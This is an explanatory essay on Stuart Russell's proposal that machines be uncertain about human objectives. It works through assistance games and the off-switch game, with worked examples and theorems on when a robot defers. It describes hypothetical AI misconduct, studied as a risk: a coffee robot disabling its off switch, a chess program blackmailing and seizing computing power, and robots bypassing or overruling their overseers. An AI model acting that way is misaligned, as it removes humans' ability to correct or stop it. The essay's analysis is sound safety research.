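# Whether uncertainty over objectives escapes the fixed-objective problem

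## What is the fixed-objective problem, and what was uncertainty meant to change?

In artificial intelligence, the fixed-objective problem is the risk that a machine does harm by competently pursuing a goal that its designers wrote down wrongly or incompletely. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell traced the problem to the definition of intelligence that the field adopted at its start, and he proposed a different one. Under his proposal, machines would aim to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Critics doubt that this removes the problem, because a designer still has to decide what the machine initially believes and how it interprets human behaviour.

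### The rational agent and its objective

Russell defines people as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines. A machine has no objectives of its own, so people supply one, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea from Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted, to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld, who proposed weighing the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea an axiomatic form, in which anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be treated as maximising a single quantity, expected utility.

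In AI, the objective is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A flight-booking program's reward function might give 10 to a punctual arrival and 0 to a late one. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, each weighted by its probability. A flight with a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. A flight with a 70 per cent chance has an expected utility of 7, so the program books the first.

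A route planner works this way when it searches for the shortest path to a destination. So does a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error how to collect the most reward over time. Control engineers similarly minimise a cost function, and economists maximise welfare. It is less clear how well this description fits the newest systems. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth describes training on a fixed reward function as the dominant paradigm, but he grants the worry that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. The arguments below are about agents that follow such a rule, at least approximately.

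### How a wrong objective does harm

The booking program's reward function omits price, so the program would pay any fare for a slightly better chance of arriving on time. If the designer adds price, the program picks a flight that leaves at four in the morning.

Russell and Norvig (2020) illustrate the problem with a self-driving car in the fourth edition of their widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*. Telling the car to reach its destination safely is not enough, because every road carries some risk and a car that put safety strictly first would stay in the garage. Designers must also decide how much risk a faster journey is worth, how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake before the passenger feels ill, and they can hardly settle all this in advance. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, described one result in Quanta Magazine's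 *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), saying she has often been stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

Russell and Norvig name the general difficulty after King Midas, who in legend asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then touched his food, his drink and his family. He got exactly what he asked for, but he had left out conditions so obvious to him that he never thought to state them.

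The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the same danger in 1960, after watching a checkers program learn to beat its creator. He wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". In a laboratory, people can interfere. Russell and Norvig observe that a bad objective does little harm there, because the researcher can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. This remedy is not available once the system is acting in the world and its effects are hard to undo.

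Capability makes the problem worse in two ways. First, a more capable system can affect more of the world. A chess program that can only move pieces does no damage by pursuing nothing but a win. Russell and Norvig consider a program that could reason and act beyond the board. It might blackmail its opponent, bribe spectators to rustle paper while the opponent thinks, or seize extra computing power. These actions would not be malfunctions, because each raises the probability of winning, which is the program's only objective.

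The second is resistance to correction. Russell (2017) notes on a slide that death is not bad in itself for a machine; "it's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 5 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.95. If it can disable the switch without losing any reward, its expected utility is 1, so it disables the switch. The owner may have had an excellent reason to stop it, such as a child in its path, but the robot's calculation doesn't include that reason.

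Some commentators had argued that a machine would resist shutdown only if somebody programmed it to preserve itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reply that a machine needs no built-in instinct for self-preservation, because staying on is useful for almost any goal.

Russell's present-day example is the software that selects content on social media. Its usual objective is click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. The software can raise that probability by showing people what they like, or by shifting them toward more extreme political views, which tend to make users easier to predict. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, a historical claim that would take far more evidence to establish than the mechanism itself. The argument about fixed objectives does not depend on that claim, because an objective that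 counts only clicks includes no penalty for changing users' opinions.

### Russell's three principles

Russell begins his repair with a new definition. Machines are *beneficial*, he writes, to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. Those objectives lie in people and not in the machine, so a machine that pursues them has to work with incomplete knowledge of what they are. He sets out the design in three principles, which Quanta Magazine quotes from the book:

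1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The machine therefore places no value of its own on staying switched on, or on coffee. Preferences here take in everything a person might care about in how the future goes, well beyond matters of taste.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." The word "initially" leaves room for learning, and the machine can become more confident as evidence comes in.
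3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." Russell reads "behaviour" broadly. It includes choices, commands, requests and permissions, and also inaction and the things and institutions that people have built.

The 2017 slides worded the principles slightly differently from the book, using "values" instead of "preferences" and calling human behaviour the "best" source of information about them. The principles recall Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but they are meant to guide researchers on what kind of machine to build, as the explainer *You Can't Fetch the Coffee If You're Dead* points out, and not to be coded into the machine as rules.

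In the 1980s AI researchers accepted that a machine cannot be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions, and they adopted probability theory to cope. But they still assumed that the machine knew its objective perfectly. That assumption is harmless in chess, where the rules define winning. It fits medical advice badly, because the wishes of the patient, the family, the doctors and the insurer vary from case to case and nobody knows them at the start. Russell treats the standard model as an extreme special case of his own model, suitable when people can state the relevant objectives completely and correctly.

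According to a set of slides by Russell (2019), the first three editions of his textbook with Norvig have the designer give the machine its objective. The publisher's description of the fourth edition lists among the changes a more general definition of AI systems that allows the agent to be uncertain about the true objectives of the people it works for. According to that edition's introduction, a machine that knows its knowledge of the objective is incomplete has an incentive to act cautiously, ask permission, learn by observation and defer to human control.

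Later chapters cover the off switch, the inference of preferences from choices, and assistance games, in which a machine tries to achieve a person's objective without knowing at first what it is. But Russell and Norvig concede that almost all the technical material in the edition still belongs to the standard model, because almost all existing research does. They also say the new approach is difficult because the mental process that leads from preferences to choices is very hard to reconstruct, and because people may not have consistent preferences.

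### Learning an unknown objective

Suppose the booking program's designer no longer claims to know what the traveller wants, and writes down two candidate reward functions instead of one. The traveller cares mostly about time in the first and mostly about money in the second. The reward parameter, written θ, indicates which candidate is true, and its value is unknown. The numbers are invented for illustration.

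| | If the traveller values time | If the traveller values money |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, expensive flight | 10 | 0 |
| Slow, cheap flight | 2 | 8 |

Suppose the program's prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, gives 0.6 to "time" and 0.4 to "money". The fast flight has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the cheap flight has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. If the program had to book at once, it would choose the fast flight.

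Suppose the traveller takes the bus to the airport when a taxi is available. To learn from this, the program needs a human model, which is an assumption about how probable each human action is under each candidate reward function. For example, the model might assume that a traveller who values time takes the bus with probability 0.2, and one who values money takes it with probability 0.8.

Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

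$$P(\theta \mid \text{bus}) = \frac{P(\text{bus} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\text{bus} \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

For "time" the product is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and for "money" it is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives the new probabilities, called the posterior, of about 0.27 and 0.73. Under the posterior, the fast flight is worth about 2.7 and the cheap flight about 6.4, so the program books the cheap one. The program has updated its probabilities for which objective is right, without anyone rewriting its objective.

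A machine can draw quite different conclusions about a person's preferences from the same behaviour, depending on what it assumes about human error. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. A machine that assumed perfectly rational play might well conclude that the player wanted to lose.

### What the dispute is about

Russell's proposal replaces one objective that the designer must get right with a range of candidates and a way of choosing among them. The objection is that this only moves the fixed objective up one level, because the designer must still get the candidates and the method of choosing right. Somebody chose the two columns of the table, the 0.6, and the 0.2 and 0.8, and the program takes them all as given. If the traveller takes the bus to cut carbon emissions, which neither column includes, every further bus ride will raise the probability the program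 assigns to money being what counts.

Russell partly agrees. He accepts that when no further evidence can arrive, uncertainty over objectives averages out into a single definite objective, here 6 for the fast flight against 4.4 for the cheap one, and the agent might as well have had a fixed reward from the start. But he replies that the averaging is no longer valid once evidence can arrive. A program with only the averaged scores would have booked the fast flight whatever the traveller did, while the program that could learn did not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that such an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone when it faces a rational human, though Neth argues that their result depends on assumptions that a real machine may well not meet.

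## How does an agent act when it is unsure of its objective?

The traveller who took the bus to the airport was trying to catch a plane, not to inform the booking program, which drew its conclusions by observing her. People who know that a machine is learning from them behave differently, by explaining, demonstrating and correcting. To model this behaviour, Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley made the human a player in a game.

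### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Later papers also call it an assistance game. The original name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a person's reward function from her behaviour by assuming she behaves optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that watched someone head for the coffee machine every morning would end up wanting coffee for itself. Second, passive watching is a poor way to learn, because a person who makes her coffee as efficiently as she can does not show the robot where she keeps the spare beans, or what to do when the pot has stood on the hot plate too long.

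An assistance game has the following parts:

- A human and a robot, each with a set of possible actions.
- A set of world states. When the human takes action $a^H$ and the robot takes action $a^R$ in state $s$, the next state follows a probability distribution that depends on all three.
- A reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which scores each combination of state and actions, with θ again marking which candidate is the true one.
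- A prior, which assigns a probability to each combination of starting state and θ.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of θ from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees θ. In each round, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see each other's actions. They receive the same reward, but the robot never observes it. A policy is a rule that chooses a player's action based on everything that player has seen so far, and a solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected total discounted reward.

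The robot in this game is unsure what the human's reward function is, but it is certain that its job is to maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that it always has "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". The game's definition does not require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both benefit from doing so because they earn the same reward.

Alan Fern and colleagues proposed a closely related model in 2014, in which a digital assistant works out a user's hidden goal and helps her reach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard it as a special case of their assistance game, in which θ represents one goal state. The main difference is that Fern's group treated the human as part of the environment, while in an assistance game she chooses her actions taking into account what the robot will learn from them.

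*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot learns from the human's action depends on her entire policy, including what she would have done with a different θ. This makes the robot's task harder in one respect.

### When uncertainty makes no difference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. Then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

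Suppose first that the robot cannot see what the human makes. Under its prior, the average value of θ is ½, so 90 paperclips have an expected worth of 45, and so do 90 staples. Fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, so the robot makes 50 of each. A robot certain that θ was ½ would do the same, so the uncertainty has no effect on behaviour in this case.

Russell accepts that uncertainty of this kind averages out, and a little algebra shows why. If nothing the robot sees depends on θ, its actions cannot depend on θ either, and the expected total reward of any policy can be rearranged:

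$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad \bar R(s,a)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,R(s,a;\theta)$$

When only the robot acts, it can evaluate a plan by computing the expected total reward under each candidate reward function and then averaging over the candidates. It gets the same result by first averaging the candidates into a single reward function, $\bar R$, and computing the expected total under that, because both calculations are weighted sums of the same terms. The robot therefore acts as if it were maximising the fixed objective $\bar R$, and it inherits whatever incentives $\bar R$ creates, including any incentive to disable an off switch.

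Now suppose the robot first watches the human make two items. The human makes two staples when θ is below a third, one item of each kind when θ is between a third and two thirds, and two paperclips when θ is higher. If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below a third, with an average of one sixth, and makes 90 staples, with an expected worth of 90 × 5/6 = 75. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips, also worth 75 on average. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The three cases are equally likely, so the robot's output is worth about 67 on average, compared with 50 for the robot that could not watch.

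As with the booking program, the robot gains by choosing after the evidence has come in. Once the human has finished, no more evidence can come, and the robot is back in the earlier position. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot working alone after the teaching ends should maximise reward for the average θ in its final beliefs. In the example, it acts as though it were certain that θ is one sixth.

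An agent that expects to learn more about its objective can behave differently before any evidence arrives. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistance game in which the human does nothing for a while and then reveals her complete reward function. During the wait, the assistant's best policy trades off expected reward against its ability to pursue a range of possible reward functions later. By this reasoning, a robot that makes office supplies would hesitate to turn all its wire into staples the day before it learns what the human wants.

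The human's behaviour changes too. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she values staples very slightly more. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would take this as a sign that she preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that under the best pair of policies she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, though a person acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

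They also compared the two styles of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot did better on every measure they used when it had seen instructive demonstrations rather than expert ones. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger games by treating them as a POMDP, a planning problem for one agent with a partly hidden state, and the same teaching behaviour appeared there. In both studies the human was an algorithm, so the results describe what people would benefit from doing and are not evidence that they do it.

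### The off-switch game

When a human presses an off switch, she also gives the robot evidence about θ. The off-switch game reduces an assistance game to this one piece of evidence. A robot is considering an action whose worth to the human is $U$. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options: it can act at once, which bypasses the human; switch itself off; or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff:

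| | Human allows the action | Human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Robot waits | $U$ | 0 |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a household robot could throw out a box of old papers. Throwing it out is worth +10 to the owner if she wants it gone and −10 if she wants to keep it. The robot assigns probability $p$, at most 0.5, to her wanting to keep it. If the robot asks, she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because she has misremembered what is in the box. The robot knows both $p$ and ε.

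Acting at once has an expected utility of

$$10(1-p)-10p=10(1-2p)$$

If the robot waits, the box goes in two cases. Either the action is good and the owner correctly approves it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − ε), or it is bad and she approves it by mistake, with probability pε. Waiting is therefore worth

$$10(1-p)(1-\varepsilon)-10p\varepsilon=10(1-p-\varepsilon)$$

Waiting is worth 10(p − ε) more than acting. The robot therefore waits only if ε is smaller than p, meaning that the owner is less likely to be wrong about the box than the robot's best guess is. With p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 6, so the robot waits.

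The robot learns a lot from the owner's answer. It started with a doubt of 0.3. By Bayes' rule, that doubt rises to about 0.79 if she says no and falls to about 0.05 if she says yes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to wait by a quantity they call Δ. Write π(U) for the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its worth to her is U. Then

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

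The first term is the expected utility of waiting. The second is the expected utility of the robot's better alternative, either acting at once or switching itself off. If Δ is positive, the robot does best to wait. In the example, Δ is 6 − 4 = 2.

Waiting can be better than the robot's other options only if π depends on U. If a coin toss or a lightning strike decided whether the robot was switched off, the action would go ahead with the same probability q whatever its worth. Waiting would then be worth q times E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. An owner with ε = 0.5 decides no better than a coin toss. For p = 0.3, waiting for her decision would be worth 2, half of what the robot gets by acting.

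### A human who makes no mistakes

Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper covers a rational human, who approves the action exactly when U is at least 0. For this case the incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=\min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}\ge 0$$

The first quantity in the brackets is the expected benefit from cases where the action is good, and the second is the expected harm from cases where it is bad. A robot that waits for a rational human gets all the benefit and none of the harm. Waiting is therefore better than acting at once by the expected harm, and better than switching off by the expected benefit. Δ is the smaller of the two because it compares waiting with the better alternative. If the owner of the papers makes no mistakes, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so Δ is 3. Whenever the robot gives some probability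 to both a good and a bad outcome, Δ is positive and waiting is the only best choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the reasoning exactly parallels a known theorem about the value of information. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by getting free information before it chooses, because it can always ignore what it learns. The robot learns from the human's verdict whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know.

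The theorem holds however confident the robot is, but the size of the incentive to ask depends heavily on its confidence. Neth shows this with Russell's example of a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. If the robot thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, booking outright is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range runs from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so the robot still asks but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

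Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a perfectly rational human, because she will do what it would have done. If there is any chance that she will get it wrong, the robot does better to bypass her. In the example, a doubt of p = 0 gives Δ = −10ε. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that people sometimes want a robot to do this. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's objective is clear and the child is a poor judge of whether the car is meeting it.

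### A human who makes mistakes

For people between the perfect judge and the toddler, the authors model a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. She lets the action go ahead with probability

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

The number β measures how erratic she is. With β = 1 she approves an action worth 2 about 88 per cent of the time and an action worth −2 about 12 per cent of the time. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit her chance of approving any action approaches 50 per cent.

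Theorem 2 assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's worth, |μ| is the size of that estimate regardless of sign, and the variance σ² measures how unsure the robot is. The slope π′(U) is the rate at which the human's probability of approval rises as the action gets better. Its average over the robot's beliefs, E[π′(U)], measures how closely her verdict tracks what is good for her. C is a correction, the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, either by pressing the switch when μ is positive or by letting the action go ahead when μ is negative.

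The formula follows from the identity E[U·π(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], which holds when U is normally distributed. If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting this from the value of waiting leaves σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the human presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth zero, so zero is subtracted instead of μ.

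The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random, like lightning. The first is what it gains because they do not. Both can be worked out for an action whose estimated worth is μ = 1:

| Robot's uncertainty σ | Human's error β | Gain from an informed verdict | Loss from corrections | Δ | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (rational) | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 | wait |
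| 1 | 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 | act |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.60 | wait |

In the first two rows, the robot stops deferring to the human as soon as she becomes erratic. In the third row, she is as erratic as in the second, but the robot is so unsure of its own estimate that her judgment is useful again.

A robot can be too uncertain about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds a robot for customers she has not met. She knows from market research how much customers' preferences vary, and she expects each customer to give the robot a noisy hint about their own. She can raise Δ, and so make the robot more deferential, by having it treat the hints as noisier than they are. But the robot produces the most value for its customers when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, and less as its uncertainty grows beyond that point.

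In the example of the papers, suppose the evidence justifies a doubt of only 0.05, and the owner still errs with probability 0.1. Acting is then worth 9 and waiting 8.5. If a designer inflates the robot's doubt to 0.3, the robot waits, and the owner loses half a point on average because she is more likely to save a box she should have thrown out than to catch a mistake. The loss is steeper when the robot has many possible actions, which is probably the more serious problem for a useful machine. A human can veto a bad proposal, but if the robot knows nothing about her preferences, the veto does not tell it which other option to propose. The paper concludes that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. A designer who relies on uncertainty therefore has to get the amount right.

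### Mistakes that differ by kind

The normal distribution and the smooth error curve simplify the mathematics, but they do not describe a choice between two outcomes such as +10 and −10. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions. It represents a fallible human as a player who, with some probability, maximises the opposite of her true utility function. This covers every kind of error, because she has only two possible answers and any mistake means picking the worse one.

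They show that the robot's decision depends on just five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, its average worth if good, its average worth if bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each of the two cases. Call them $g$, $v_+$, $v_-$, $r_+$ and $r_-$. Acting at once beats waiting when

$$g\,(1-r_+)\,v_+ \;>\; (1-g)\,r_-\,|v_-|$$

The left-hand side is the benefit the robot expects to lose when the human refuses good actions, and the right-hand side is the harm it expects her to prevent. For the box of papers, with p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the lost benefit is 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.7 and the prevented harm is 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7. The difference is 2, the same Δ as before.

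A supervisor who blocks every harmful action is ideal from a safety point of view, but a robot can still have reason to bypass her if she also blocks too many helpful ones. Suppose an owner never lets the robot throw out a box she wants to keep, but refuses half the time when she would be glad to see it go. There is a 0.3 chance that she wants to keep the box, and throwing it out would harm her by 10 if she does and benefit her by 10 if she doesn't. Asking her prevents an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3 but forgoes an expected benefit of 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5. The robot therefore acts without asking, even though it shares her objective and correctly predicts how often she refuses.

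Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the game as cooperative, whereas Wängberg and colleagues allow for conflict between the players. Even a robot that maximises the human's payoff may disagree with her about what is good for her on a particular occasion.

All of these calculations also assume that asking causes no loss. If waiting for an answer causes the household some loss, the robot with p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1 will wait only if that loss is below 2. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game require feedback to cause no loss.

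### What the robot knows and the human doesn't

Theorem 1 depends on the human knowing everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues, including Russell, drop that assumption. In their version, each player sees only part of the situation, and the human is perfectly rational given what she sees.

In their example a human wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of 0:

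| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well.

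So an assistant with the right objective and a rational human partner acts without asking her half the time. It asks only when the code is modern, because modern code crashes the wrong machine while legacy code does it little harm, and because the human can then infer from the question that the code is modern.

The original result provably holds again when the human knows everything the assistant knows, meaning the assistant can always defer without loss. When the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these cases, telling the human more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the human sees only the leading digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy is always to ask. If she sees the full number, the best policy is to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking, and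 the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

The assistant can also defer less when it has less information or when it can send the human a longer message before acting. In one construction, allowing a single extra message changes the assistant from always asking to asking with an arbitrarily small probability. Full deference returns only when the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen.

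Garber and colleagues built these games to show that such reversals are possible, and leave open how often the reversals occur in real situations. The assistant bypasses the human only where this raises her expected payoff, so one can ask why anybody should object. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff function in the model may not capture everything the human cares about. A designer may value oversight for reasons the function omits. That is a fair answer, but it brings back the fixed-objective problem, because the assistant is now too confident in an incomplete payoff function.

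### What the proof assumes about the robot

Neth looks at limits that come from how the robot reasons, rather than from the human and what she knows. He traces the link between deference and learning to a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. "Free" also means that learning changes only the agent's beliefs, which would not be true if the robot's proposal changed what Alice wants.

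Some agents do not maximise expected utility. Decision theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes describe many people better than expected utility theory does. An agent that follows such a theory may turn down free information, because it gives special weight to the risk that the evidence will be misleading. Agents that do not assign precise probabilities may do the same. An anonymous referee suggested that designers could avoid building machines that reason in these ways. Neth grants that this is reasonable but sees a drawback, since many people are sensitive to risk and would want their machines to be so too.

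It is also difficult to make an agent certain that it will update correctly. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general, and even approximating it is hard. An advanced agent that knows it is a physical system would give some probability to updating wrongly. Neth has shown that, however small this probability is, there are situations in which the agent does best to refuse free information. This result breaks the guarantee, but it does not show that refusals would be common. An agent that updates nearly correctly might rarely face such situations.

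His objection about misleading signals applies to much more ordinary cases. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot learns Alice's true preferences, but in practice it may mishear her, and she may lie or deceive herself. Suppose the hotel is worth anywhere between −10 and 90 to her, and her answer is misleading with probability ε. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the robot books without asking if ε is more than about 1.2 per cent.

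The threshold is so low because Alice loses 45 on average if she wrongly refuses, but only 5 if the robot wrongly books. In the papers' example, where the loss is 10 for either mistake, a robot with the same 10 per cent doubt would tolerate an error rate of up to 10 per cent. Neth adds that, for any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough will not ask.

This robot meets all of Good's conditions and still values information. It refuses to defer because deferring would commit it to doing what the human answers, whereas learning would let it hear the answer and then do what it thinks best. In the box of papers example, the robot's doubt is 0.05 and the owner errs with probability 0.1. If she says no, the robot's doubt rises only to 0.32, so a robot that was free to choose would still throw out the box, and hearing her answer would neither harm the robot nor help the owner.

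If a human is more likely to be mistaken than the robot, the robot serves her better by overruling her, and an observer who shared its beliefs would agree. Neth accepts this for a robot with a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly in advance, and the robot's deference depends on the probabilities they gave it. Neth imagines a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange as a side effect. If the robot is confident enough that people would approve, and thinks their signals might be misleading, it will go ahead without asking. People would want to be asked about a change like that, and one such case might be enough for a catastrophe, even if the robot deferred on every other occasion.

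Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove that a machine will be beneficial. Interesting proofs need strong assumptions about how the machine reasons, which real machines may not satisfy, while weaker assumptions cover more machines but support few proofs. He leaves open whether there are useful assumptions in between. When the supervisor's error rate is known, though, the condition for waiting is already clear. The designer sets the household robot's doubt about the box of papers, and the owner has no say in it. If her error rate is 10 per cent, a robot with a doubt of 0.3 waits for her, while one with a doubt of 0.05 throws the box out.

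## Are a prior and a human model just a fixed objective one level up?

The household robot's doubt about the box is not the only thing its designer chose. The designer also chose the assumed error rate of 10 per cent and the list of things the owner might want, which has only two entries. Set out in full, the critics' objection to Russell's proposal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A fixed objective is dangerous because the designer may get it wrong, and nothing people do afterwards will lead the machine to revise it.
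2. A machine that is unsure of its objective still works out what to do from a list of candidate reward functions, a prior and a human model. The designer writes all three, and the machine treats them as certainly correct.
3. A mistake in these inputs can make the machine do harm just as competently, and nothing people do afterwards will lead it to revise them.
4. So uncertainty over objectives moves the fixed-objective problem up one level without solving it.

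Russell supplies the premise about fixed objectives, and the premise about the machine's inputs follows from a theorem that he and his colleagues proved. The weak point is the claim that people cannot correct a mistake in the inputs, because they can correct mistakes in some inputs but not others.

### One problem with one known reward function

A robot is looking for keys that are in one of two drawers. It knows what counts as success, how likely the keys are to be in each drawer, and how likely it is to hear a rattle if it shakes the right one, but it doesn't know where the keys are. The robot's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent knows the reward function and the probabilities but sees only part of the state.

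The box of papers becomes the same kind of problem if the owner's wishes count as one more fact about the world:

- The hidden state is a pair (s, θ). Here s records where the box is, and θ records whether the owner wants to keep it. A game with |S| world states and |Θ| candidate reward functions becomes a problem with |S| × |Θ| states.
- The world part of the pair changes as it did before, and θ never changes.
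- The observation is the owner's answer. The human model supplies its probability: she says no with probability 0.9 if she wants to keep the box and 0.1 if she doesn't.
- The starting probabilities are the prior, 0.3 for "keep" and 0.7 for "throw out".
- The reward function takes the whole pair as its input:

$$\tilde R\big((s,\theta),a^H,a^R\big)=R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$$

θ is an unknown setting of the reward function on the right but part of the situation being scored on the left, so the function $\tilde R$ has nothing unknown in it. The robot is certain that throwing out the box scores +10 in one state and −10 in the other. The solution is the same as before, with 4 for acting at once and 6 for asking. The robot asks the owner for the same reason that the other robot shakes a drawer, which is to find out which state it is in.

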